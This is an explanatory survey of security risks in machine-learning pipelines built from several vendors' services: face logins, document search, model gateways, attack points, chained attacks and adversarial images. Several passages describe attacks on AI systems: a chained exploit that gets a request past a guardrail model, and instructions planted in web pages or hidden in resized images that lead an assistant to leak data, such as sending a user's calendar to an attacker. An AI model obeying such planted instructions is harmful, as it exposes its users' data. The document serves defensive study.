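# Security of Machine-Learning Pipelines Built from Several Vendors' Services

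## Pipelines assembled from several companies' models

Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) means selling access to a model that stays on the seller's computers. A customer sends an input over the internet, usually through a paid application programming interface (API), and receives the model's output. Many products chain several such services. For example, a company's help page may pass a visitor's question through one firm's model, use the result to search a second firm's database, and have a third firm's model write the answer.

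A pipeline is a sequence of models and data stores in which the output of one is the input of the next. The integrator is the company that assembles the pipeline and is accountable to its users. A vendor hosts one component. An intermediary, such as a gateway or a reseller, passes requests between the integrator and a vendor.

Companies use other vendors' models largely because of cost. Only a few organisations have the resources to train large language models, and the rest use them through APIs (Shetty, 2025, *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*). The drawback is that each company generally sees and controls only the part of the pipeline it runs. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes this point about AI supply chains in general. An attacker may target any part of the pipeline, and no company in it can see the whole.

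### Encoders, embeddings and matching

An encoder is a model that turns an input, such as a face or a text, into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. It is trained to give similar inputs, such as two photos of one person or two paragraphs about refunds, embeddings that lie close together. In face recognition, an embedding is called a template. Shetty uses a film review to show how an embedding service differs from ordinary MLaaS. A sentiment classifier returns the label "positive", while an embedding service returns the review's embedding and the buyer decides what to do with it.

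The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so the dot product alone gives the similarity.

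The matching step compares an embedding with one or more stored ones. It returns a score, a yes-or-no decision or the nearest stored items. With x for the input, e for the encoder and m for the matching step, the pipeline is

y = m(e(x))

The stored embeddings belong to m, as does any threshold, the similarity score above which two embeddings count as a match. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines a face recognition system in the same terms, as a pair of procedures. Enrolment takes a photo, computes its template t and stores t. Authentication takes a new photo, computes its template and accepts if the two templates are close enough. The paper measures closeness by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a similarity threshold of 0.9 is a distance threshold of 0.1.

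Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a user enrols and the encoder returns t = (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). The squares of the entries add up to 1, so t has length 1. A new photo of the same user the next day gives p = (0.60, 0.48, 0.64). Its similarity to t is 0.288 + 0.288 + 0.4096 = 0.9856, which is an angle of just under 10 degrees. A stranger's photo gives s = (0.8, 0, −0.6). Its similarity to t is 0.384 + 0 − 0.384 = 0, which is a right angle. At a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts p and rejects s.

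Real photos separate less cleanly. Sunglasses or bad light can push one person's embeddings apart, and two different people can look alike. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts:

FMR(τ) = (different-person pairs with similarity above τ) / (all different-person pairs tested)

Raising the threshold τ lowers the FMR but turns away more genuine users. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for logins, require an FMR of one in 10,000 or lower for all demographic groups. They also recommend that a system wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine comparisons. The FMR requirement concerns "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face without trying to resemble the user. NIST warns that the FMR does not account for people who actively try to impersonate a user.

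A login to a named account compares one photo with one template. A nearest-neighbour search compares a query with a whole collection and returns the k most similar items. If the collection holds t and s, whose similarities to the query p are 0.9856 and 0.096, a search with k = 1 returns t. A vector store is a database that does this quickly over many embeddings. Without a threshold, the search always returns something, even if the best match is poor. A threshold can exclude poor matches, but the chance of a false match grows with the size of the collection. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, a stranger checked against 10,000 enrolled people would match at least one of them about 63% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

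### A face login built on a bought API

Paik and colleagues report that several deployed products let users log in with a selfie and buy the face recognition from a cloud company, with Amazon Rekognition or Tencent Cloud as the encoder. In AWS's manual for Rekognition, *Understanding non-storage and storage API operations* describes a similar system for a building entrance. The integrator sends in scanned badge photos, and Rekognition extracts a vector from each face and stores it in a collection. When an employee arrives, the integrator sends the camera image, and Rekognition searches the collection. If the similarity score is high enough, say 99%, the integrator lets the employee in.

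Here m is split between the companies. Rekognition computes e(x) and the score, while the integrator's own software (or a human reviewer) compares the score with a threshold and decides. In its service card for the October 2024 release, AWS states that the service never returns face vectors, so the integrator does not see the embeddings of its own users. The collection, which holds vectors but no photos, belongs to the integrator's account but is stored on the vendor's servers. According to AWS's *Managing face collections, faces, and users*, each new collection is tied to the latest version of the face model at the time of its creation. AWS also states that it does not keep the image bytes it receives, though the service card mentions an opt-out from training on customer content.

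The scores run from 0 to 100. The vendors do not publish the formula, so outsiders cannot assume that a score is a cosine multiplied by 100. AWS suggests a threshold such as 95 for identity checks and perhaps 80 for sorting family photos. At 95, the testing laboratory iBeta measured a true non-match rate of at least 99.99988% in each of six demographic groups. This is equivalent to a false match rate (FMR) of at most about 1.2 in a million, far below NIST's limit. But iBeta used sharp, well-lit, unobstructed photos, and AWS tells customers to run their own tests, since the integrator chooses both the threshold and the camera.

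### A document search with three vendors

In the second example, staff ask questions about their company's documents. The integrator cuts the documents into passages and sends each one, as plain text, to an embedding API. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* describes such a service. The customer's request carries a secret API key, and the response contains a vector of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers by default, depending on the model. The smaller model can process about 62,500 pages per dollar. The integrator then saves the vectors in a vector store hosted by a second company.

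When a question x comes in, the integrator sends it to the same encoder and retrieves the k nearest passages from the store. It then puts those passages and the question in the prompt of a third company's language model. This is commonly called retrieval-augmented generation. If g is the language model, the answer is g(x, m(e(x))).

Unlike Rekognition, an embedding API returns the vector itself, so embeddings pass between companies. This is a risk because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text from them.

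The split also causes problems when there is no attacker. *After using the text embedding-3-large model*, a post on the forum of the vector-store company Pinecone, describes an integrator's move from an older OpenAI encoder to a newer one. The integrator rebuilt the whole index with the new encoder, but the scores still fell so far that the old threshold became useless. The store was apparently computing the scores correctly, because the integrator recomputed them separately and got almost the same numbers. A threshold is only valid for the encoder it was tuned on, and in this pipeline the encoder and the store come from different companies.

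### A language-model request through a gateway

In the third example, an application sends a prompt to a language model through a gateway, also called a router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The client sends its request with a credential the router issued. The router checks the caller, picks a model-provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the response and records the usage for billing. The client's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider, so the prompt and response exist inside the router as readable text.

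One model may have many hosts. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, compares a model's hosts by effective price, response speed and failure rate. It then picks one at random, giving better hosts a higher chance, and tries another if the request fails. The answer to an input x is y = f_r(x), where f_r is the model as run by the chosen host r. Some hosts quantize the model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory, and OpenRouter's documentation warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. The gateway chooses the host by default, but an integrator can restrict its requests to particular hosts, precisions, prices or data policies.

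Each host also has its own rules on keeping prompts and training on them. An integrator can tell OpenRouter to avoid hosts that train on prompts, but that setting does not control what OpenRouter itself does with the prompts.

A gateway either pays the hosts through its own accounts or uses provider keys that the integrator deposits with it. OpenRouter's *BYOK* ("bring your own key") accepts AWS access keys and Google service-account keys as well as ordinary API keys. Cloudflare's *BYOK (Store Keys)* describes a similar key store for its gateway.

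| | Face login | Document search | Gateway request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Integrator, recognition vendor | Integrator and embedding vendor; the language-model vendor gets the question and the retrieved passages | Integrator, gateway, chosen host |
| Embedding | Recognition vendor only | Embedding vendor, integrator, vector-store vendor | None changes hands |
| Stored collection | On the recognition vendor's servers, in the integrator's account | With the vector-store vendor | None, apart from prompts that a company on the route retains |
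| Threshold | Integrator | Integrator, if it sets a minimum score | None |
| Credentials | Integrator holds the key to its vendor account | Integrator holds a key for each vendor | Integrator holds the gateway's key; the gateway holds the keys to the hosts |

### One vendor's pipeline and models run in-house

A single company can run a whole chain of models. Rekognition, for example, finds the face, crops and straightens it, converts it to a vector, and compares the vectors. AWS runs all four steps, so it can inspect every intermediate value and change two steps together. The face login involves other companies only because the photo comes from outside AWS and the decision is made there too.

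An integrator can also download a model and run it on its own machines. The photo, the embedding, the collection and the threshold then stay in-house, and the integrator can verify that the model file has not changed. It still has to trust whoever trained and published the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats that dependence as a separate boundary, between a provider and its upstream suppliers. The paper also describes an intermediate arrangement, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which a model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. An integrator can also combine downloaded and hosted components, but a document search with a downloaded encoder and a hosted vector store still sends its embeddings to another company.

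NIST's guidelines recommend comparing biometrics on the user's own device because a central service offers more scope for large-scale attacks.

### From biometrics as a service to hosted language models

The idea of buying recognition in parts predates today's language models. *Biometrics-as-a-Service* (Talreja, Ferrett and colleagues, 2017) proposed a framework in which the phone only captured images and the cloud did the heavy computation, including feature extraction and matching. In the prototype, which ran on 22 servers, a user uploaded two images of eyes and got back a match score. Outside developers could build matching algorithms on a virtual machine that mirrored the server's software, then upload them. They would earn a micropayment each time the system used one.

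Users could name an algorithm. If they named none, the system measured the irises in the two images and chose a general matcher for the eye region when the smaller radius fell below a set value, and an iris matcher otherwise. The 2017 design therefore already separated the roles of user, cloud operator and matcher developer, and a user could receive a score from an algorithm that someone else's rule had picked. A modern gateway's choice of host is similar in that respect.

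Companies also began selling embeddings, OpenAI, Google and Cohere among them, and hosted language models came to market too. Zhou and colleagues list how security changed when the hosted model became a language model. Instructions and data now arrive through the same channel, as text. An attacker can also turn the model against its operator. And customers share more of the underlying system, because one running service batches their requests, reuses stored work between them and bills by usage.

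The market around these models is now large. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 distinct actors, or 4,520 after dropping those that appear only rarely. Their search relied on public documents, so it misses private deals. It also started from 36 large model providers, so coverage is weaker for organisations further from them. It probably undercounts small vendors of a single component, such as a face matcher.

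## Attack points and trust boundaries

An attack point is a component or link where someone could observe or change what a system does. The attack surface is the set of all attack points. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties that cannot check each other. An adversary is a person or organisation with a certain kind of access and an aim, such as a stranger who can stand in front of a camera and wants to get into the building.

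In the face login at a building entrance, the camera is an attack point because someone can hold up a photo of an employee. The face collection is another, because anyone with the key to the integrator's AWS account could add a face to it. The link between AWS's encoder and its matching step is a third, but it stays within one company because AWS runs both ends. The boundary between the two companies is where the integrator sends AWS an image and gets back a score. The integrator cannot check how AWS computed the score, and AWS cannot check that the image came from a live camera. A stranger can reach only the camera, while a dishonest AWS engineer might reach the encoder and the collection but not the lock on the door.

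### Eight attack points in a biometric system

In 2001, Ratha, Connell and Bolle of IBM published a model of fingerprint recognition with eight attack points. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* (Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey, 2018) describes it as the first threat model for fingerprint systems. The model's "feature extractor" is an encoder, and its "matcher" is the matching step. The table applies the eight points to the face login and to a hypothetical system in which three companies host the encoder, the matcher and the template database.

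| Attack point | Typical attack | Face login through one vendor | Three separate hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor | Show a fake finger, a photo or a mask | Integrator's camera | Integrator's camera |
| 2. Link from sensor to extractor | Replay an old recording | **Integrator to vendor** | **Integrator to encoder host** |
| 3. Feature extractor | Make it output features the attacker chose | Inside the vendor | Inside the encoder host |
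| 4. Link from extractor to matcher | Swap the template on its way | Inside the vendor | **Encoder host to matcher host** |
| 5. Matcher | Force a high or low score | Inside the vendor | Inside the matcher host |
| 6. Template database | Add, replace or delete templates | Vendor's servers, integrator's account | Inside the database host |
| 7. Link from database to matcher | Alter stored templates on their way | Inside the vendor | **Database host to matcher host** |
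| 8. Final decision | Override the result | **Vendor to integrator** | **Matcher host to integrator** |

Bold type marks the company boundaries, two in the face login and four in the system with separate hosts. *Security in biometric systems* (Serratosa, 2020) sorts the eight points into machines (1, 3, 5 and 6) and communication channels (2, 4, 7 and 8). The four channels are the same points as the four company boundaries in the system with separate hosts.

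This matters most for the link between extractor and matcher. Serratosa considers an attack there extremely difficult if both are in one physical device, but very feasible if the features travel to another machine over an insecure channel. In *Biometrics 101* (2002), Bolle, Connell and colleagues likewise call the threat "very real" when a fingerprint's features go to a remote matcher. The *Study Report on Biometrics in E-Authentication* (2007), from INCITS, a US standards committee, points out that combining two steps in one component can remove the link between them, along with the attacks on that link.

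Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering a template in transit, but it does not protect the template from the receiving company, which has to decrypt it before use. The boundary between two companies therefore remains an attack point even when the connection is secure.

Later models include more attack points. Bolle and colleagues list 11, including the enrolment station, its link to the database and the application that the login protects. Joshi and colleagues list 16 and describe another framework with more than 20. The longer lists mostly reflect a more detailed diagram, so the number of points is a poor measure of danger. But enrolment was a real omission. Bolle and colleagues argue that the system is only as secure as its enrolment database. If someone adds the wrong picture to the badge photos, the face login will repeatedly admit an intruder even though the camera, encoder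 and matcher all work correctly.

### Trust boundaries in hosted language models

The eight-point model leaves out two adversaries that matter in hosted services: other customers of the same vendor, and a vendor that does not deliver what it sold. Zhou and colleagues include both in their November 2026 survey of language-model services. They divide a service into five layers:

- **Model supply:** the training data, the models and any versions fine-tuned for customers.
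- **Inference runtime:** the software that schedules requests and runs the model.
- **Interface:** the API, which also counts usage for billing.
- **Context assembly:** the integrator's code, which builds the prompt from instructions, questions and retrieved text.
- **Output:** the answer and any actions that follow from it.

With a public API, the vendor runs the model supply, the runtime and the interface, and the integrator assembles the context. Five trust boundaries separate the parties:

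- **Client and interface.** Everything an outside caller sends or learns passes through here, including how long a response takes.
- **Customer and customer.** On a shared model, one customer's requests can affect how quickly another's finish.
- **Inside the prompt.** The developer's instructions, the user's question and third-party documents deserve different levels of trust. Current models have no mechanism that enforces the difference.
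- **Customer and provider.** The customer hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. An intermediary may stand in the provider's place.
- **Provider and suppliers.** The provider depends on other people's data, model files and software libraries.

Zhou and colleagues discuss only language models, but most of these boundaries also apply to a face login. The boundary inside the prompt has no obvious counterpart there, since a face encoder takes no instructions.

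The survey also defines six classes of adversary by what they can reach. A query-only user sends requests and reads the replies. A customization user uploads training data to a vendor's fine-tuning service. A content injector controls a document, web page or tool response that ends up in someone else's prompt. A side-channel observer cannot read content but can measure response times or the sizes of encrypted packets. A provider or intermediary sees the prompts, the outputs and how the model runs. A supply-chain attacker tampers with data, model files or software before they reach the provider. One person can belong to several classes.

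There are six security goals. The first two are the confidentiality of the model and the application built on it, and the confidentiality of users' data. Behavioural integrity means that the model follows its provider's policy and ranks the developer's instructions above the user's. Service integrity means that the model that runs and the usage that is billed match the contract. The last two goals are availability at a bounded cost, and accountability, which is the ability to trace outputs and audit what happened.

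### The document search, link by link

The next table applies these ideas to the document search.

| Link | What crosses it | Who could attack there | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sources to integrator | Files and web pages for the index | Anyone who can write or edit one | Influence over later answers |
| Employee to integrator | Questions | A curious employee, or someone with a stolen login | Passages they have no right to read |
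| Integrator to embedding vendor | Every passage and question as plain text, and an API key | The vendor's staff, or an intruder there | The text of the whole collection |
| Embedding vendor to integrator | Embeddings | The vendor, or a supplier that tampered with the encoder | Control over which texts count as similar |
| Integrator to vector store | Embeddings, plus the passages if the integrator keeps them there | The store's staff, or a thief with the store's key | The text or an approximation of it, and the chance to add or delete entries |
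| Vector store to integrator | The nearest items and their scores | The store's staff, or an intruder there | A say in what the language model reads |
| Integrator to language-model vendor | Instructions, the question and the retrieved passages | The vendor, a gateway on the route, or another customer who measures timing | The prompt, or partial guesses about it |
| Language-model vendor to integrator | The answer and a token count | The vendor or a gateway | An altered answer, savings from a cheaper model, or a padded bill |

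Researchers have studied these links unevenly. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies: 52 of attacks, 50 of defences and 18 that measured or benchmarked something. They also grouped the studies by six goals, with some studies counted under more than one. Of the 120, 53 (44.2%) concern model behaviour, 46 concern user data and 25 concern the confidentiality of models and applications. Seven concern service integrity, five concern availability and cost, and five concern accountability. Only 16 studies (13.3%) address any of these last three goals.

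Only six of the 70 attack and measurement studies treat the provider or intermediary as the adversary. Three of these reconstruct text from embeddings held by a storage company, and two examine providers that misreport what they serve. Very few studies therefore cover the bottom row of the table.

Zhou and colleagues searched for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records, of which 91 studies survived screening. They added 29 more by following citations and running targeted searches. Because the literature on model behaviour is so large, they included only representative studies of it, but they aimed for complete coverage of the other goals. The true share of behaviour research is therefore probably higher than 44.2%, which strengthens their finding. The sample contains 28 studies from 2025, down from 55 in 2024, a drop they attribute to slow indexing and fewer citations.

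The classification also involved judgment. One author classified all the studies, and a second independently classified 30 of them. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the category (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The number of papers on an attack reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous it is. Attacks by providers may be rare, or outsiders may find them hard to study.

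### Attack graphs and chained flaws

An attack graph shows how attacks connect, whereas a table of links treats each attack separately. The graph's nodes are things an attacker may have, such as a password, a piece of knowledge or control of a component, and its arrows are the steps that lead from one to the next. A chain of attacks is a path from what the attacker has at the start to what they want.

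The face login has at least two such paths. In the first, the attacker obtains a photo of an employee and shows it to the camera. In the second, the attacker steals the integrator's key to the vendor account, adds their own face to the collection and walks up to the camera. A camera that can detect printed photos blocks the first path but not the second, because there the attacker shows a live face.

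The chance that a whole path succeeds is

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance that a step works, given that the earlier steps did. Three steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together about 73% of the time. Long chains are thus usually less reliable than short ones, but they can reach targets that no single flaw exposes.

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) search for such chains automatically in *Cascade*. They collected 100 papers on attacks against models and 100 published software vulnerabilities, and added known hardware attacks. Their framework takes a description of a pipeline, the attacker's goal and one of three levels of access. A remote attacker can only send queries or add files. A privileged attacker controls some part of the pipeline, such as a database or the scheduler. A hardware attacker can exploit the machines themselves. A language model then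 proposes combinations of flaws, tests them and revises them until one works or time runs out.

The main example is a pipeline with two safeguards in front of the model that writes the answer. A query enhancer rewrites each request, which tends to spoil carefully worded attacks, and a guardrail model blocks harmful requests. The attack first uses a software flaw to crash the enhancer, which the pipeline treats as optional and skips. Next, a memory fault changes the guardrail's copy of the request so that it looks harmless. The answering model receives an unaltered copy, which contains an adversarial prompt that gets it to comply. The attack depends on two components holding separate copies of the same request, with nothing comparing them. A pipeline that combines one vendor's guardrail with another's language model could have the same gap.

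The reported success rates range from 57% to 77%, depending on the variant. The 75% figure, for example, is the product of 0.973 for the memory fault, 0.94 for the guardrail and 0.82 for the answering model. Banerjee and colleagues took the first number from earlier hardware research and the other two from their own results. They left out the chance of crashing the enhancer and assumed that requests which get past the guardrail are no harder than average to push through the answering model. The attacker must also know the pipeline's structure and run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail, which is a demanding requirement if each vendor uses its own servers. The example therefore shows that such chains are possible, but it is weak evidence about how often they would work against a real product.

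Zhou and colleagues illustrate several attacks on a document-search application that reaches its model through an intermediary. Malicious instructions from a web page enter the prompt and cause the application to send its context to the attacker. Meanwhile, another customer recovers the developer's instructions from response times, and the intermediary substitutes a cheaper model. Only the planted instructions and the resulting leak form a chain; the other two attacks are independent. The example was not tested experimentally, and none of the 120 studies evaluates how protections at different layers work together.

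### Adversaries who work together

Collusion lets two adversaries combine access that neither has alone. Suppose the vector store returns only passage numbers and the integrator keeps the text. An outsider who gets a document into the index controls what it says but cannot make the search return it. A dishonest employee of the store can choose which passages come back but cannot write new ones. Together they can write a passage and make the search return it.

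Biometrics researchers have long worried about a simpler case, in which an intruder bribes someone at the enrolment desk. Bolle and colleagues note that an intruder can easily register a false or stolen identity with the enrolment supervisor's help. INCITS recommends keeping the matcher and template database at a secure location, but concedes that this does not stop collusion. It also recommends dividing duties among staff. Joshi and colleagues suggest, for example, that separate departments issue identity cards, check documents and record fingerprints. Collusion is still possible, but an attacker has to recruit more people.

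A single party can end up with several vendors' access even if the vendors don't conspire. One company might buy another, or two vendors might rent servers from the same cloud provider. More simply, an intruder at the integrator may find the keys to every vendor in one place.

### Do more vendors mean more risk?

Each vendor adds a credential, a network link, a copy of the data and an update channel to the pipeline, which probably makes it riskier. These four are worth checking separately.

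The access a key grants matters more than the number of keys. The document search needs a key for each vendor. A gateway reduces the integrator's keys to one, but a thief who steals that key can use every model the integrator reaches through the gateway.

Extra network links add risk, even with encryption. According to Zhou and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic of commercial AI assistants, which sent one token per packet. They used only the packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of the responses and infer the topic of 55%.

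How much an extra copy matters depends on its contents. A vector store that holds only embeddings reveals less than one that also holds the passages.

The point about updates is weaker, because an integrator that runs a model in-house still has to get updates from somewhere. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of the model-sharing site Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts that ran code when loaded.

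Even if all four additions are real, whether the total risk goes up depends on the alternative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year and that breaches are independent. With n vendors, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which is 2% for one vendor and about 5.9% for three. If any single breach is enough to cause the harm, three vendors are worse than one equally secure vendor. They may still be better than an integrator that runs everything itself and has a 10% chance of a breach. If the harm requires breaching all three, the chance falls to 0.02³, or eight in a million. Shared staff, suppliers or cloud servers would raise that last figure a lot, because the breaches would no longer be independent.

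A specialist could plausibly protect its part of the pipeline better than a small integrator with no security team. But a hosted service also brings in other customers, who would have no access to an in-house system, and the specialist's advantage has to outweigh the risk of sharing with them. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Gu and colleagues of 17 commercial API providers in late 2024. It detected prompt caching, the reuse of earlier work to speed up later requests, at eight of them. Seven shared the cache across users, which can let one customer test guesses about another's prompts by measuring response times.

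Splitting data among vendors can stop any one company from seeing everything, but only if the integrator actually divides the data. In the document search, the embedding vendor receives every passage and every question, and the other vendors are additional recipients. Similarly, adding a gateway lets another company read the whole prompt and does not reduce what the model's host can read.

Counting the companies that could each cause a given harm alone is therefore more useful than counting vendors. In the document search, the embedding vendor can read the whole collection, and so can the vector-store vendor if the passages are stored there. If the integrator runs a downloaded encoder and keeps the passages on its own machines, neither vendor receives the full text, although the vector-store vendor still holds the embeddings. The language-model vendor sees only what each search retrieves.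 The integrator can read everything, however many vendors it uses.

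## Inputs that fool the whole chain

An outsider with no access to any company's systems can still choose what goes into the pipeline. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, define it as follows. A classifier f has an adversarial example x + δ if

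f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and δ is the change, called the perturbation. Its size, ‖δ‖, is usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The limit ε is small enough that a person would still see the same picture. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as a match with a certain employee.

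Now take a pipeline of two models, h₁ and h₂, whose output is h₂(h₁(x)). A perturbation fools the last model if

h₂(h₁(x) + δ) ≠ h₂(h₁(x))

and it fools the system if

h₂(h₁(x + δ)) ≠ h₂(h₁(x))

An outsider can edit only x, and h₁ may crop out, shrink or blur the perturbation before it reaches h₂. An attack that works on a model in the laboratory can therefore fail on a product that contains the same model.

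### Must an attacker beat every stage?

Many face logins include a liveness check, a model that tries to tell a live face from a photo or a screen. An attacker then has to beat both the liveness check and the face matcher. If 20% of adversarial images pass the liveness check and 30% match the victim, an integrator might estimate that 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% do both, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, each further stage lowers the estimate, making a long chain look very safe.

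Multiplying is correct if each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having worked, as in the formula for attack paths. This argument instead uses success rates measured on each stage separately, which gives the same answer only if the successes are independent. Without independence, all that follows from two rates p₁ and p₂ is

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose 20 out of 100 images pass the liveness check and 30 match the victim. All of the 20 might be among the 30, or none of them might be, so the share that passes both checks is somewhere between 0% and 20%.

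The chance that an input fools every model in a chain can be lower than the product of its chances against each model separately. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, point out that attacks on recognition alone often leave visible traces of a fake, so the liveness check filters out many of them. They therefore optimised one image against both models at once. A pixel change that helps with one model can hurt with the other, and part of their method reduces this conflict. They report better results than earlier attacks achieved.

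The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the attacker does not adapt. The 20% and 30% rates apply to one attack method, and a different method has different rates. One kind of attack can also make another more effective. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) identifies four such combinations, including one in which adversarial examples help an attacker infer properties of a model's training data.

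### Keep on Swimming

Collado and Stangl (*Keep on Swimming*, 2024) tested what an adaptive attacker can do with partial knowledge. Their attacker can send inputs to the first model and see its output, but cannot build a copy of it. For the last model, the attacker has a stand-in, such as a similar open model, and uses it to find pixel changes that push the answer in the desired direction. Collado and Stangl believe theirs is the first attack designed for this situation.

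The attack is a loop:

1. Run the image through h₁, which cuts out a region.
2. Perturb that region for a number of steps, using the stand-in for h₂.
3. Paste the region back into the full image and run h₁ again.
4. If h₁ cuts out the same region, stop if the system gives the desired answer, and otherwise keep perturbing. If the region has moved, carry on from the new one, with the changes made so far still in it.

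The test used photos of handwritten cheques. A text detector called CRAFT located the amount written in figures, and a handwriting reader from Microsoft turned it into characters. The goal was to make the system read a different, chosen amount, such as 100.00 instead of 79.12. Each of three methods was tried 20 times, and all three used the same underlying attack on the handwriting reader.

| Method | Success | Wrong characters, region alone | Wrong characters, full cheque | Mean squared change | Time per cheque |
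|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the reader only | 5% | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.39 | 50 s |
| Average over random crops | 25% | 0.85 | 2.25 | 0.53 | 375 s |
| Keep on Swimming | 80% | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 85 s |

"Wrong characters" is the average number of single-character edits between the system's reading and the attacker's target. In the top row, the reading is 0.7 characters from the target when the reader receives the altered region directly, but 4.8 when the whole cheque goes through the detector. The perturbation can shift the box that the detector cuts out, which makes the attack fail. In an older remedy, averaging over random crops, the attacker perturbs ten slightly different crops and averages the results. Keep on Swimming instead checks what the detector actually does.

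An integrator who had tested only the reader attack would have estimated the risk at 5%, but a better method, Keep on Swimming, fooled the same two models 80% of the time. These figures are rough because they are based on 20 attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94% for Keep on Swimming and 9% to 49% for random crops, so the ranking is fairly reliable but the size of the gap is uncertain.

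The experiment has more serious limits. Both components were public, and Collado and Stangl used the reader's own image encoder as the stand-in for it, so the experiment does not show how well an imperfect stand-in would work. They used only cheques on which the detector had found the amount correctly. They also attacked only the figures, so a bank that also read the amount in words might notice the mismatch.

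The attacker also has to see what the first model returns. A finished product usually hides this, but the first vendor may sell the same model to anyone. Paik and Hwang prepared attacks on face logins by buying access to the target's API. Finally, the attacker must be able to paste the first model's output back into the input, which works for a crop but not for an embedding. The attack therefore suits a face detector followed by an encoder much better than an encoder followed by a matching step.

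### Preprocessing as an obstacle

Most vision systems crop, resize or compress an image before a model receives it. This preprocessing hinders attackers who ignore it. Sitawarin and colleagues studied attacks in which the attacker sees only the system's final label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a standard attack needed an average perturbation size of 3.7 against an image classifier alone and 28.5 against one with a preprocessor in front.

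Much of the difference arises because the attack changes pixels that the system discards. If the system crops a 256-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels, changes near the border have no effect. With this crop, the perturbation that one attack needed rose from 3.6 to 4.2, a factor of 1.17, which is close to the ratio of the widths, 256/224 = 1.14. When the system shrinks an image from 1,024 pixels to 224 by keeping single pixels and discarding the rest, the ratio is 4.57, and the same attack needed a perturbation of 16.5, about 4.6 times as large as without resizing.

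An attacker who knows which pixels survive preprocessing can avoid wasting effort on the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues identified common preprocessors with a few hundred queries, and their adapted attack brought the figure for cropping back to 3.6. Even their least efficient adapted attack beat every attack that ignored the preprocessing.

Face recognition shows the same pattern. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) altered photos so that a system would fail to recognise the person. They knew the recognition model but varied the face detector that crops the photo. Attacks tuned to one detector succeeded almost every time with that detector, but in the worst cases only 22% of the time with another. Optimising over several detectors and resizing methods raised one attack's success against an unmatched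 detector from 66% to 90%. The attacker's detectors came from the same software library as the ones in the test, so a private vendor's detector might be harder to anticipate. The attacks also aimed to avoid a match, which is a different problem from impersonating an employee.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tests photos altered to protect people from face recognition. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, was harder to evade, with protection reaching 74% at best. The exact figure depends on the score threshold for a match, and the test data did not show where to set it because no pair of different people scored above 10 out of 100.

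*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that even routine compression can greatly weaken adversarial examples. In *MissClick* (2026), which concerns models that choose where to click on a screen, compression and blurring both cut attack success substantially. But compression also lowered one model's accuracy on ordinary screens from 84.2% to 79.3%, and the attack had not been optimised to survive it. These measures give an integrator some protection against careless attackers, but the results of Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that they give much less against someone who has studied the pipeline.

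### When resizing or decoding is the weak point

Preprocessing can also make new attacks possible. A resizing algorithm computes each pixel of the small image from a few pixels of the large one. In the 1,024-to-224 example, only about one pixel in 21 remains. An attacker who controls those pixels largely controls the small image, while the large one can still look ordinary.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes using image scaling to hide written instructions in a picture. A user gave a harmless-looking picture to Google's Gemini command-line assistant. When the picture was shrunk, text appeared that led the assistant to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The attack succeeded because a default setting in a connected tool approved every action without asking. The technique also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google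 Assistant and other products, though the researchers first had to work out which resizing algorithm each one used.

Adapting to the target seems to matter here too. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) refined their images using feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash and succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

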